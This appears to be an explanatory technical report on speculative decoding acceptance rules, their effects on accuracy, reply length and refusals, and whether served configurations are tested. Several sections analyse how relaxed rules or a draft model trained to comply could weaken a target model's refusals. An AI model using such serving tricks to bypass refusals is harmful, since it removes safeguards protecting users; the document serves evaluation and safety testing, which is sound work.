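If a rule for accepting single draft tokens exactly preserves the target model's distribution p, its acceptance rate is at most 1 − TV(p, q), where q is the draft model's distribution and TV is total variation distance. Let k(x) be the probability that the draft model proposes token x and the rule accepts it. Then k(x) ≤ q(x), because the draft model proposes x with probability q(x). Also, k(x) ≤ p(x), because otherwise x would appear in the output more often than under p. So k(x) ≤ min(p(x), q(x)), and summing over all tokens gives an acceptance rate of at most 1 − TV(p, q).

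If the engine accepts each draft with the same probability β, independently of the others, and the draft model proposes N tokens, then the average number of tokens per run of the target is:

(1 − βᴺ⁺¹) / (1 − β)

With three draft tokens and an acceptance rate of β = 0.7, each target-model pass produces 2.5 tokens on average. At β = 0.9 it produces 3.4, about 36% more. The gap widens with longer drafts, because a draft token is accepted only if all those before it are. vLLM (2026) reports that on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first of seven draft tokens is accepted more than 70% of the time and the last less than 10%. A constant acceptance rate of 70% at each position would give similar figures, since 0.7⁷ is about 8%.

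Engineers can raise the number of accepted tokens without giving up exactness. They can train a draft model that agrees with the target more often, propose several candidates for each position, or use block verification, which SGLang and some versions of vLLM offer. Block verification evaluates the draft tokens jointly and can keep tokens past the point where the ordinary check would have stopped. This doesn't contradict the cap above, which applies to a single draft token evaluated by itself.

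Beyond that, more acceptance means a different output. Let r be the distribution that a relaxed rule produces. By the same argument as before, the rule must reject at least TV(q, r) of drafts. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so:

rejection rate + TV(r, p) ≥ TV(q, p)

Wang and colleagues credit this result to an earlier theoretical paper, which also shows that the best possible rules meet the bound exactly. In the example, TV(q, p) is 0.3, so cutting rejections from 30% to 10% must shift the output distribution by at least 0.2 in total variation distance. The relaxed rules differ in how they use the deviation they allow.

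### Interpolation and lenience

*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives the output distribution of most published relaxed rules and finds that they are less varied than they look. One group mixes the two models' distributions. Interpolation does this openly, by checking drafts against a weighted average instead of against the target:

r(x) = λp(x) + (1 − λ)q(x)

The acceptance rate is 1 − λ × TV(p, q), where λ is the weight on the target. With λ = 0.5, 85% of drafts in the example are accepted. The output distribution becomes (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), so the chance of a refusal falls from 50% to 35%.

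In DIVERSED, a small network sets the weight at every step, using the internal states of both models. Wang and colleagues train it with a reward for good final results, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, plus a bonus for accepting draft tokens. The network can then learn to give more weight to the target where a wrong token would ruin the calculation and to the draft model elsewhere. This training doesn't teach it to preserve refusals unless the prompts include requests the target would refuse and the reward counts those refusals.

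Lenience, which goes back to one of the original papers on speculative decoding, raises the acceptance probability to:

min(1, p(x) / (ℓ × q(x)))

A lenience factor ℓ of 1 gives strict acceptance, and with smaller values the engine accepts more draft tokens. With ℓ = 0.5 and the usual replacement rule, the engine keeps "Sure" 80% of the time instead of 40%. It accepts 90% of draft tokens overall, and the output distribution is (0.30, 0.30, 0.40).

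In this example, lenience weakens the refusal more than interpolation does, but unlike interpolation, it caps each token's probability at p(x)/ℓ, however strongly the draft model favours that token. Suppose instead that the target model assigns 0.99 to "Sorry" and 0.01 to "Sure", while the draft model assigns them 0.20 and 0.80. Lenience of 0.5 can at most double the probability of "Sure" to 0.02, so "Sorry" stays at 0.98. Equal interpolation averages 0.99 and 0.20, which lowers "Sorry" to 0.595.

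That protection reduces the speedup. With the firm refusal, lenience accepts 22% of drafts, compared with 21% under strict acceptance and about 60% under interpolation. The limit also applies to each token separately, so over ten tokens a particular text could become up to 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely as under the target.

### Judges and truncation rules

A learned judge is a classifier that takes a draft token the strict rule might reject and predicts whether keeping it would do any harm. If it predicts no harm, the engine keeps the token. Otherwise, the engine keeps it with the usual probability, p(x)/q(x). In the example, if the judge predicts that keeping "Sure" would do no harm, the output follows the draft model exactly and the chance of a refusal drops from 50% to 20%. Otherwise, the output follows the target model and the chance stays at 50%.

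The result therefore depends on what the judge has learned. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* trained its judge on disagreements from 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems and 880 programming problems. Such a judge may be good at telling a harmless change of wording from a wrong digit, but it hasn't been trained to recognize that replacing "Sorry" with "Sure" matters.

Truncation rules take a different approach. They make a list of tokens that the target considers plausible and accept any draft on the list. SpecCascade, one such method, sets the cut-off at a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. The typical acceptance rule in Medusa, a system that drafts with extra output layers on the target, uses:

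p(x) ≥ min(ε, δ × e^(−H))

H is the entropy of the target's distribution, so the cut-off can be lower when the target is uncertain. With illustrative settings of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the cut-off in the example is 0.1 and all three tokens pass, so the engine accepts every draft.

Once a token is on the list, its probability under the target no longer matters. The output follows the draft model's distribution, restricted to the list and rescaled to sum to one. In the borderline example, that distribution is q, so the chance of a refusal depends only on the draft model and falls to 20%. With the firm refusal, "Sure" falls below the cut-off, so the model always refuses, which is slightly more often than without truncation.

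The table compares the rules. The distance column gives total variation from the target.

| Rule | "Sorry", "Could", "Sure" | Drafts accepted | Distance | "Sorry" when the target has 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 70% | 0 | 0.99 |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.5 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | 85% | 0.15 | 0.595 |
| Lenience, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Judge that approves of "Sure" | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
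| Truncation, cut-off 0.1 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 100% | 0.30 | 1.00 |

In the borderline case, every rule in the table reaches the theoretical optimum, since the rejection rate and the distance add up to 0.3. Optimal here means only that no rule with the same distance could have a lower rejection rate. Under the theorem, a shift in probability from "Sorry" to "Sure" counts the same as an equal shift between two synonyms.

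Truncation can also do worse than the optimum. Suppose SpecCascade's cut-off is half the top token's probability, or 0.25, which removes "Sure" from the list. The engine then accepts only 50% of drafts, fewer than under strict acceptance, and the output distribution is (0.40, 0.60, 0). Sampling from the target with the same cut-off and no draft model would give (0.625, 0.375, 0).

This second distribution is the fair baseline for a truncation rule. Removing unlikely tokens can improve accuracy by itself, so a comparison with the untruncated target can hide the damage from the draft model. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* attributes much of the good performance reported in earlier papers to truncation.

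### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding needs no random acceptance test. The draft model proposes its top token, and the engine keeps it if it is also the target model's top token. Otherwise, the engine uses the target's top token. The text is the same as the target would have generated alone, apart from differences caused by rounding.

Acceptance now depends on which token each model ranks first, not on the total variation distance between their distributions. In the example, the draft model proposes "Sure" but the target ranks "Sorry" first, so the engine rejects the draft every time. If both models ranked the same token first, the engine would accept the draft every time, even if their probabilities were very different.

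Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, analyses two ways of relaxing this check:

- additive: keep x if p(x) > p(top) − t
- multiplicative: keep x if p(x) > α × p(top)

"Sure" has a probability of 0.2 and "Sorry" has 0.5, so the additive rule keeps "Sure" if t is above 0.3, and the multiplicative rule keeps it if α is below 0.4. When a rule keeps "Sure", the model always complies instead of always refusing. With random sampling, the relaxed rules only changed how likely each reply was.

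Sharma also calculates how far the draft model can diverge from the target before a rejection becomes possible. In the example, the two models must share a top token if KL(p‖q) is below about 0.025 nats. With a multiplicative α of 0.5, which would keep "Could" as well as "Sorry", acceptance is certain up to about 0.066 nats. The draft model's actual divergence is 0.27 nats, so neither guarantee applies. Even when the relaxed guarantee applies, the accepted token may differ from the one the target would have chosen.

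### Relaxed acceptance in TensorRT-LLM

TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving engine, has an optional relaxed acceptance rule for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. It applies this rule only while the model is reasoning and uses the strict greedy check for the final answer. Nvidia's *DeepSeek R1 MTP Implementation and Optimization* justifies this by arguing that the reasoning uses many tokens and its quality may have limited impact on the answer.

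The engine takes the target's ten most probable tokens, removes those that fall too far behind the first, and accepts the draft if it matches any that remain. A setting called delta, with a recommended value of 0.6, controls how far behind is too far. Nvidia's own pages disagree on what delta means:

- in the blog post, a token stays if p(x) ≥ p(top) − 0.6
- in TensorRT-LLM's documentation, it stays if ln p(top) − ln p(x) ≤ 0.6, which means p(x) must be at least 55% of p(top)

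In the example, the blog's cut-off is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so all three tokens qualify and the engine accepts "Sure". The documentation's cut-off is 0.27, so "Could" qualifies but "Sure" doesn't. Under the blog's version, the engine would accept any of the ten tokens, however unlikely, whenever the top token's probability is below 0.6. Sharma describes the rule as multiplicative, which agrees with the documentation.

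Relaxed acceptance gives a modest gain in speed over strict acceptance. With 4-bit weights, eight B200 GPUs and one request at a time, speculative decoding with strict acceptance made the model 2.16 times as fast as it was without speculation, and relaxed acceptance raised that to 2.33 times. NVIDIA's *Pushing Latency Boundaries* reports that the average number of tokens per run of the target model rose from 2.82 to 3.10. It also gives accuracy with and without the relaxed rule, and the last column of the table converts the difference into a number of questions.

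| Benchmark | Questions | Strict | Relaxed | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 12,032 | 84.0% | 81.2% | −337 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,684 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 0 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 96.0% | 96.2% | +1 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 338 | 36.0% | 39.0% | +10 |
| LiveCodeBench | 315 | 62.0% | 66.0% | +13 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 71.0% | 69.2% | −4 |
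| AIME 2024 | 30 | 68.0% | 74.0% | +2 |

The only difference in the table that clearly exceeds chance is a loss, although the mix of gains and losses seems to support Nvidia's conclusion that the rule has "limited influence on accuracy". On MMLU-Pro, which has by far the most questions, the score drops by 2.8 points, which means about a sixth more wrong answers. The standard error of a difference between two independent runs would be about half a point, so the drop is very unlikely to be chance. On LiveCodeBench, the standard error is nearly 4 points, about as large as the gain, so the gain could be chance.

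The MMLU-Pro result also counts against the argument that errors in the reasoning hardly matter. Strict acceptance in the final answer reproduces what the target model would write after the same reasoning, but the relaxed rule has already altered that reasoning. It could also affect refusals if the model decides whether to refuse while reasoning. Neither of Nvidia's posts includes a refusal test.

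### Options in other engines

Modular, the company behind the MAX engine, offers the same rule for reasoning with the same settings and leaves it off by default, according to Modular's *SpeculativeConfig*. Its earlier defaults are less clear. In July 2026, Modular said in its guide to speculative decoding that the technique sped up generation "without changing the model's outputs", but the guide listed "typical-acceptance" as the default for two drafting methods. Medusa's lossy rule has the same name. The guide didn't explain what the setting computed, so operators couldn't use it to confirm the claim. By November, the option was no longer on the configuration page.

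SGLang has two acceptance thresholds, one for single tokens and one that accumulates across steps. Both are 1.0 by default. According to its documentation, lower values of the single-token threshold "accept more aggressively", but there is no formula, so an operator can't calculate the resulting distribution from the documentation. Sharma classifies SGLang's relaxation as multiplicative and based on sampling, which suggests it is close to lenience. Separate settings for rejection sampling and block verification preserve the target's distribution.

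The version of vLLM for Huawei's Ascend chips includes a lossy option called Entropy Verify, also off by default. vLLM Ascend's *Speculative Decoding Guide* gives its threshold as:

min(e^(−0.4H), 0.95)

These are the default settings. The threshold falls as the target's entropy H rises, so the engine accepts more drafts where the target is less certain. The threshold is about 0.66 in the running example and 0.95 for the firm refusal. Like Medusa's rule, this rule is most permissive where the target is undecided, as it is in a borderline refusal. The guide warns of "minor precision degradation" and advises operators to test their own workload first.

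vLLM's names for its checking methods are easy to misread. In March 2026, it had methods called "strict" and "probabilistic", and the second might sound like a relaxed rule. But a vLLM developer who reviewed a change to this code called both of them rejection sampling and expected the probabilistic one to need more computation. vLLM's code reference also states that its sampler "strictly follows" the original exact algorithm. The names probably distinguish two exact methods. A strict check can draw a token from the target and keep the draft only if the two match, which needs no draft probabilities but would accept just 29% of drafts in the example. The min(1, p/q) rule needs both sets of probabilities and accepts 70%. The Ascend guide now calls this rule "standard", and it is the default.

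The change under review added a third method, "synthetic", which does break the guarantee. TheEpicDolphin (2026), in *[Model Runner V2] Enable forcing a specific acceptance rate during rejection sampling*, explains that it accepts drafts at a rate the user chooses, for testing and debugging. The two models' probabilities don't affect the decision. At a rate of 100%, the draft model writes everything except the bonus tokens, and the speed figures look excellent. The Ascend guide tells operators never to use it in production. AMD's *Forced acceptance length* describes a similar mode in the company's ATOM engine, which logs a startup warning that "output text and accuracy are meaningless".

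Even people who work on these engines can forget what the guarantee implies. Shortly after TheEpicDolphin's change, the contributor SandishKumarHN lowered the pass mark of an accuracy test from 0.93 to 0.91 in a personal copy of vLLM, because a Nemotron model using speculative decoding had fallen just short. SandishKumarHN explained that recent changes could "marginally affect the acceptance rate and therefore the final accuracy score". With exact checking, the acceptance rate affects only speed. The lower score must have come from something else, such as noise or a fault in the new code, and a lower pass mark would make a fault harder to notice.

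## How much do relaxed acceptance rules change answers and refusals?

Some relaxed rules barely reduce accuracy and others lose most of it, depending largely on how they handle tokens to which the draft model assigns too high a probability. Relaxed rules also tend to make replies longer, which can cancel the time they save. Their effect on refusals is unknown. The one large refusal test of speculative decoding ran at temperature zero and probably never used a relaxed rule.

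### The fair baseline for truncation rules

The fair baseline for a truncation rule is the target model sampling from the same shortened list of tokens. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* therefore compares SpecCascade with min-p sampling, and typical acceptance with η-sampling. Each baseline shortens the list in the same way as the rule it is compared with, but uses strict acceptance.

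The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over each method's settings. The drafts came from EAGLE-3, a small network that uses the target model's internal states to propose a tree of possible continuations.

| Method | MATH | MBPP+ (code) | INCLUDE (multilingual) | BFCL (tool use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 73.2 | 59.3 | 35.5 | 86.0 |
| Min-p sampling | 76.9 | 61.8 | 37.0 | 86.6 |
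| SpecCascade | 76.2 | 60.7 | 33.3 | 85.4 |
| η-sampling | 76.1 | 62.2 | 36.7 | 86.3 |
| Typical acceptance | 69.8 | 56.9 | 27.9 | 81.4 |

SpecCascade seems to add 3 points on MATH when compared with sampling without truncation, but it scores 0.7 points lower than min-p sampling, which is the fair baseline. Against that baseline, it loses 0.7 to 3.7 points and generates 1% to 7% more tokens per second. Typical acceptance loses 5 to 9 points and is 7% to 23% faster.

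The paper also reports that SpecCascade's loss grows with task difficulty, from 0.38 points on GSM8K to 6.67 on AIME. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and AIME has 30, so those losses are equivalent to five GSM8K problems and two AIME problems. Harder tasks may well suffer more because they need longer reasoning, but a difference of two problems is weak evidence for that.

A better draft model doesn't fully solve the problem with EAGLE-3. If the draft model draws its tokens at random and matches the target perfectly, a truncation rule gives the same output as truncated sampling. But EAGLE-3 proposes its most probable tokens instead of drawing at random. In the earlier borderline request, the target opens with "Sorry" half the time. A perfect copy of the target would always propose "Sorry" first, and the rule would always keep it, so every output would open with "Sorry", as in greedy decoding.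 The paper's formula for the KL divergence in this setting is the average of log(Z / p(x)), where Z is the total target probability of the tokens on the list. For this perfect draft model, that is log(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats.

### Capping the tokens that the draft model overrates

Lenience preserved accuracy much better than interpolation in the same study. This advantage could have come from its cap on overrated tokens or its different treatment of underrated ones, so the researchers built two hybrid rules, each with one of these features. They tested both on MBPP+ with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 target and a 0.5-billion-parameter draft model. A lower setting means a more relaxed rule.

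| Setting | Tokens per step, no cap | Accuracy, no cap | Tokens per step, cap | Accuracy, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.15 | 50.3% | 5.59 | 75.9% |
| 0.4 | 7.93 | 56.6% | 5.57 | 75.1% |
| 0.6 | 6.80 | 60.9% | 5.54 | 75.7% |
| 0.8 | 5.95 | 66.1% | 5.54 | 75.1% |

The cap kept accuracy close to strict acceptance at every setting, while the uncapped rule lost up to a third of its correct answers. But the capped rule gained almost no speed. At a setting of 0.2, a token can have up to five times its probability under the target, yet the engine accepted only 1% more tokens per step than at 0.8. Most of the rejected tokens must therefore have had more than five times as much probability under the draft model as under the target. This draft model is 144 times smaller than its target. A closer match might produce fewer errors this large, which would let the capped rule gain more speed.

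Learned judges gave the best trade-off between speed and accuracy, and one beat strict acceptance on MATH. Their performance on other tasks was hard to predict. A judge trained on nine parts mathematics to one part programming averaged 76.7% on MBPP+, a programming test, while one trained on the reverse proportions averaged 57.9%. Some of that difference arose because the mathematics-heavy judge was stricter, accepting 5.8 tokens per step compared with 8.3 for the other. But a judge trained on equal parts scored 60.1%, well below the 71.6% of one trained on three parts mathematics to seven parts programming. A judge's training data is therefore a poor guide to its performance on code, and an even poorer guide to its effect on refusals, which the data didn't cover.

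### Longer replies can cancel the speedup

Strict acceptance preserves the distribution of replies, and therefore their average length. A relaxed rule can change that length, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, measured by how much. They compared five relaxed rules with strict acceptance on six benchmarks and twelve pairs of target and draft models, for a total of 360 comparisons. The four target models had between 8 and 20 billion parameters.

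They use the term round for one run of the target model, including the drafting before it. With the same draft model and draft length, decoding time is roughly proportional to the number of rounds:

rounds, relaxed ÷ strict = (reply length, relaxed ÷ strict) ÷ (tokens per round, relaxed ÷ strict)

At their loosest settings, the relaxed rules produced 1.34 times as many tokens per round on average, but replies were also 1.54 times as long on average. If strict acceptance produces 2.5 tokens per round, a 1,000-token reply takes 400 rounds. The relaxed rules would need about 299 rounds for a reply of the same length, but about 460 for one 1.54 times as long.

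The typical case is better than the averages suggest, with a median reply length 1.08 times the length under strict acceptance. Replies clearly grew in 172 of the 360 comparisons and clearly shrank in 67. The median relaxed rule needed 7% fewer rounds than strict acceptance, although 114 comparisons needed more. On the two model pairs that Wang and colleagues timed, the median saving in rounds was 4%, but there was no saving in time.

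| Rule | Tokens per round | Reply length | Rounds | Average accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentored decoding | 1.21× | 1.21× | 0.98× | 3 points |
| Cactus | 1.74× | 2.51× | 1.31× | 19 points |
| Speculative cascade, "opt" version | 1.41× | 1.55× | 1.01× | 14 points |
| Fuzzy speculative decoding | 1.22× | 1.46× | 1.31× | 21 points |
| Speculative cascade, token version | 1.11× | 0.96× | 0.86× | 0.5 points |

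Mentored decoding and Cactus raise the probability of the drafted token while limiting the distance from the target model's distribution. The fuzzy rule and the "opt" cascade accept the draft model's choice outright whenever a test at that position passes.

Cactus lengthened replies the most on average, mostly because it made those from Llama-3.1-8B with EAGLE drafts 4 to 13 times as long. A round with six draft tokens can produce at most seven tokens, and Llama with EAGLE-3 already produced 2.67 under strict acceptance, so accepting every draft would increase tokens per round only 2.6-fold, too little to make up for the longer replies. Hao and Mou designed the rule as a more careful alternative to typical acceptance, which they criticize in *Cactus* for distorting the target's distribution.

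However, the Llama tests didn't use the complete Cactus rule. For some model pairs, including Llama with EAGLE drafts, Wang and colleagues could change only the acceptance test and had to keep the ordinary replacement step. The most extreme figures may therefore be weak evidence about Cactus as published. The other four rules still lengthened replies by an average of 30% and produced only 24% more tokens per round.

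A small increase in output length can cancel a modest speedup. Nvidia's relaxed acceptance for DeepSeek-R1 raised the number of tokens per run of the target model by about 10%, so reasoning that was about 10% longer would cancel the gain. Nvidia published its speed figures in tokens per second, which doesn't account for longer reasoning.

### Why the replies get longer

Strict acceptance already keeps every draft token to which the target model gives at least as much probability as the draft model does. Any extra token that a relaxed rule keeps is therefore one to which the draft model gives more probability than the target does, the same kind of token that the cap limits. In a sample of GPT-OSS-20B runs, Wang and colleagues examined the tokens that only the relaxed rule would have kept. For every rule except the token cascade, the target gave these tokens a median probability between 0.01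 and 0.09. The median for tokens that both the strict and relaxed rules kept was between 0.78 and 0.93.

Unlikely tokens also lengthen replies under strict acceptance. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 made GPT-OSS-20B's replies to GSM8K problems 1.27 times as long. At a temperature of 1.5, they were 3.9 times as long as at 1.0, and accuracy was only 31%. Why unlikely tokens lead a model to write more remains unexplained.

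In the reasoning models, most of the extra text was in the reasoning, not the final answer. It was also concentrated in a few replies. Typically, the 10% of cases that grew most contained 59% of the extra tokens. On GSM8K, at least half of the extra tokens came after the model had written the correct answer. On AIME, most came before the model had written it. GPT-OSS-20B reached the answer after a median of 3,865 tokens with relaxed acceptance and 1,721 with strict acceptance.

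The choice of draft model had a large effect on reply length. Llama's replies were 3.3 times as long on average with EAGLE-3 drafts but only 1.1 times as long with drafts from a separate 1-billion-parameter Llama. When small Qwen3 models drafted for Qwen3-8B, replies didn't clearly lengthen in any of 60 comparisons.

The effect also depends on the sampling settings. These tests used a temperature of 1.0 and no truncation, which allows more unlikely tokens than many deployments do. At 0.6, the temperature Qwen recommends for Qwen3-8B, three of the rules no longer lengthened replies on the two benchmarks tested, but the "opt" cascade still made replies 1.5 times as long. Operators who use a model's recommended settings may therefore see a smaller effect than the averages suggest.

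### Lost accuracy and unfinished answers

Accuracy fell by at least two points in 198 of the 300 comparisons where answers could be checked for correctness. That count includes some noise, because each problem was run once per rule and a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The token cascade lost only half a point on average, yet 22 of its 60 comparisons counted as losses. But the three most aggressive rules (Cactus, the fuzzy rule and the "opt" cascade) lost accuracy in 143 of 180 comparisons, by 14 to 21 points on average.

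The largest reductions in rounds often came with the largest drops in accuracy. On LiveCodeBench, Cactus cut the rounds for a distilled DeepSeek model to 44% of the number needed under strict acceptance, but accuracy fell from 58% to 2%.

Some runs counted as wrong because they reached the benchmark's token limit without giving an answer. The median share of runs that reached the limit was 11% with relaxed rules and 4% with strict acceptance. When Wang and colleagues forced the model to stop and answer in 1,132 relaxed runs that were still reasoning near the limit, the number of correct answers rose from 126 to 439.

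Some of that recovery corrects errors that the relaxed rules didn't cause. More than half of the newly correct answers came from Qwen3-8B on GSM8K problems, where a 2,048-token limit also cut off a quarter of the model's strict runs. Forcing the strict runs to answer in the same way would show how many correct answers were lost because of the relaxed rules.

### The rule that stays close to the target

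The token cascade was the only rule in the study that was faster on average and kept nearly all of its accuracy. It accepts any draft token among the target model's top choices. For other tokens, it uses scaled-down target probabilities, so it can reject tokens that strict acceptance would keep. The extra tokens it accepted were usually the target's first or second choice, with a median probability of 0.29.

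This result is less impressive against the fair baseline, a target that also samples from a truncated vocabulary. The token cascade comes from the same research as SpecCascade and likewise favours the target's top tokens, but Wang and colleagues compared it with the target sampling from its full vocabulary. Reducing the chance of unlikely tokens may by itself have raised accuracy and shortened replies, hiding some harm from the draft model. The July study found this pattern for SpecCascade on MATH, with a gain over the untruncated target and a small loss against the truncated one. An operator who would otherwise sample without truncation does save 14% of rounds, but one who already uses min-p sampling may save less and lose some accuracy.

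### Refusals at temperature zero

None of these benchmarks includes harmful requests. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether an unsafe draft model can weaken the target model's refusals. The main experiment used vLLM 0.19 and three pairs of small models, with targets of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Its 953 prompts included 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 120 jailbreak prompts.

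The three targets refused 79%, 97% and 98% of the AdvBench requests, and speculative decoding left all three rates unchanged. Kadadekar then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama draft model to prefer harmful answers, on human preference data with the labels reversed. By itself, this model refused 2% of harmful requests, down from 93% before this training. When it drafted for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, all 4,006 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those produced with the original draft model.

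Strict greedy checking should produce identical text, because the engine always outputs the target model's top token, whatever the draft model proposes. The experiment is therefore useful mainly as a check for software faults. Reporting the acceptance rates of both draft models would make it stronger, because an engine that had failed to load the altered model would also have produced identical text.

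With speculative decoding, 9.3% of outputs across the three pairs differed from those of the target alone, which Kadadekar attributes to rounding. The automatic scoring changed between safe and unsafe for 10 of 2,859 outputs. Switching from one 16-bit number format to another left only 36% to 53% of outputs identical, but changed AdvBench refusals by at most one point. These figures give a rough noise floor for refusal tests that use greedy decoding.

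Kadadekar concludes that the refusal rates are equivalent to within 3 points, but also estimates that testing a single model pair could reliably detect only changes of at least 7.4 to 8.3 points. This limit doesn't matter for the altered draft model, because identical outputs have identical refusal rates. For the other comparisons, the test can rule out only fairly large changes.

### Was the "typical acceptance" test relaxed?

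The evidence suggests that the main comparison didn't test a relaxed rule, even though half of it is labeled "typical acceptance", which is one. Kadadekar selected the two methods with vLLM's "strict" and "probabilistic" settings, which are probably both exact, as explained earlier. Wang and colleagues had to modify vLLM 0.26.0 to run their experiments because it offered no relaxed rule.

The label probably comes from older software. In version 0.9.0, vLLM's *typical acceptance sampler* did implement Medusa's rule, and Kadadekar's results use the same name for the "probabilistic" runs. In version 0.19, the two settings may not have differed. In April 2026, the contributor bedeks (2026) reported in *Wire draft_probs into probabilistic draft_model rejection* that one part of vLLM never passed the draft model's probabilities to the check, even with "probabilistic" selected, so the check used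 the method that works without them. Kadadekar's figures fit this explanation because, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama target, both settings gave an overall safety score of 36.32% on the same prompts.

Even the real typical acceptance rule might have changed nothing at temperature zero. If the engine applies the temperature before the check, the target's top token has a probability of 1 and the entropy is zero. With the illustrative settings used earlier, the cut-off is then 0.1, and only the top token passes. Relaxed greedy rules can change the output only if they use the probabilities from before the temperature is applied, as TensorRT-LLM's rule for DeepSeek-R1 appears to do. A test of that rule could therefore show whether it affects refusals, even at temperature zero.

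### The missing refusal experiment

Kadadekar also looked for earlier work that counted refusals with and without speculative decoding, and found only one example, a 2025 method that uses a safety-trained draft model to make the target harder to jailbreak. Its effect was large, comparable to cutting the attack success rate from 70% to 11%. A draft model can therefore change refusals a great deal when the acceptance rule lets it influence the output. The survey found no such counts for typical acceptance or for ordinary strict speculative decoding.

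The table gives the refusal rates that a test at ordinary temperatures might find, calculated from the formulas for the relaxed rules. The calculation assumes that the first token decides whether a reply is a refusal, and that the draft model refuses 2% of the time, as Kadadekar's altered model does.

| Rule | Target refuses 98% of the time | Target refuses 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 98% | 50% |
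| Interpolation, equal weights | 50% | 26% |
| Lenience of 0.5 | 96% | 2% |
| Truncation, cut-off 0.1 | 100% | 2% |

As in the earlier examples, only interpolation would seriously weaken firm refusals, but with lenience or truncation, the draft model would almost entirely determine whether borderline requests are refused. A test that used only blatantly harmful requests could therefore make lenience and truncation look safe. These effects should be much smaller with a normal draft model from the same family as the target, since it would refuse most of the same requests.

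A good experiment would use random sampling at the model's recommended settings and send the same prompts to several configurations:

- the target alone, run twice at different batch sizes to measure the noise floor
- the target with strict speculative decoding, to check the implementation
- the target with a relaxed rule and its normal draft model
- the target with the same relaxed rule and a draft model trained to comply
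- for a truncation rule, the target alone with the same truncation

The prompts should include clearly harmful requests, borderline ones and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Each prompt needs many replies, because replies are sampled randomly and a single one can't measure the probability of a refusal. Each configuration would need about 3,800 independent replies to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 90% to 88%.

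Longer reasoning complicates the scoring. A model that reaches its token limit while still reasoning has neither refused nor helped, but a search for stock refusal phrases would count its reply as compliance. Such replies should be scored as a separate category, and the results should include reply lengths.

Researchers could use existing implementations of relaxed acceptance. TensorRT-LLM and Modular's MAX engine offer it during reasoning, and Wang and colleagues have released their changes to vLLM. Newer versions of vLLM may also have a built-in relaxed rule, because the menu on its *sample* reference page now lists "FLy Verification", the name of a method that keeps some mismatched draft tokens when they seem to preserve the meaning.

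## Did the developer test the configuration that is served?

The developer trains some approximations into the model's weights and recommends others in its documentation. Serving engines add more options, and the host, the company that runs the model for users, decides which to switch on. The developer can test only the settings it knows about, so its published results are less likely to cover choices made later in this process.

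| Who chose the setting | Example | Published tests | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, in training | DeepSeek's sparse attention | Benchmarks, user preference, long texts | None listed |
| Developer, by recommendation | Qwen's YaRN setting for long prompts | Validation to 131,072 tokens for Qwen3 | Unknown |
| Serving engine | FP8 cache in vLLM, relaxed acceptance in TensorRT-LLM | Retrieval, mathematics, science, code, general knowledge | Not in the engine makers' studies |
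| Host | Cache eviction, faster token selection | Rarely published | Usually unknown |

"Unknown" means just that, since a company may run a test and never publish it.

### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, trained one of its models to skip most of the context. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Before each attention step, a small component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

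I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

The indexer has a few heads, numbered j, that take little compute and have their own short queries and keys. Their weights wⱼ depend on the current token. The layer then computes attention over only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which is 1.6% of a 131,072-token context.

In a text shorter than 2,048 tokens, the indexer leaves nothing out, so the layer attends to everything. Selection errors should therefore not affect a short harmful request that gets a short reply. But with a reasoning model, the text can easily pass 2,048 tokens before the model refuses or complies.

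DeepSeek started from an existing model, V3.1-Terminus. It first trained only the indexer to imitate the model's full attention, using 2.1 billion tokens of text. It then turned on token selection and trained all the weights on another 944 billion tokens. The later training that turned the model into an assistant also used sparse attention, including a reinforcement learning stage that covered reasoning, agent tasks and what DeepSeek calls human alignment. So, unlike a model with an add-on method for skipping tokens, this one learned any refusals from that training with the attention method that users get.

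To check for losses, DeepSeek compared an experimental version of the new model with V3.1-Terminus. It found no substantial drop on benchmarks for short and long texts. The two models had similar ratings on ChatbotArena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the experimental version, which uses sparse attention, scored four points higher.

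This is good evidence that users didn't lose much by the switch, but weaker evidence that skipping tokens is harmless. The sparse model was trained on almost a trillion more tokens than the model it was compared with, which could have hidden a loss. A fairer control would be the old model trained on the same extra text with full attention.

DeepSeek doesn't mention refusals in this comparison. The benchmarks in the paper's main results table cover knowledge, mathematics, programming, search and tool use, and none of them measures refusals. ChatbotArena votes might reflect a large change in how often the model refuses ordinary requests, but probably not a change in how it handles rare, dangerous requests.

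### What DeepSeek states about its newer models

The next generation kept the method and made it more aggressive. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how some layers compress the cached entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, then apply sparse attention to the compressed entries. The V4 model card from DeepSeek (2026) covers architecture, licences and training data. It contains no test results, whether for safety or accuracy, and refers readers elsewhere for the software requirements.

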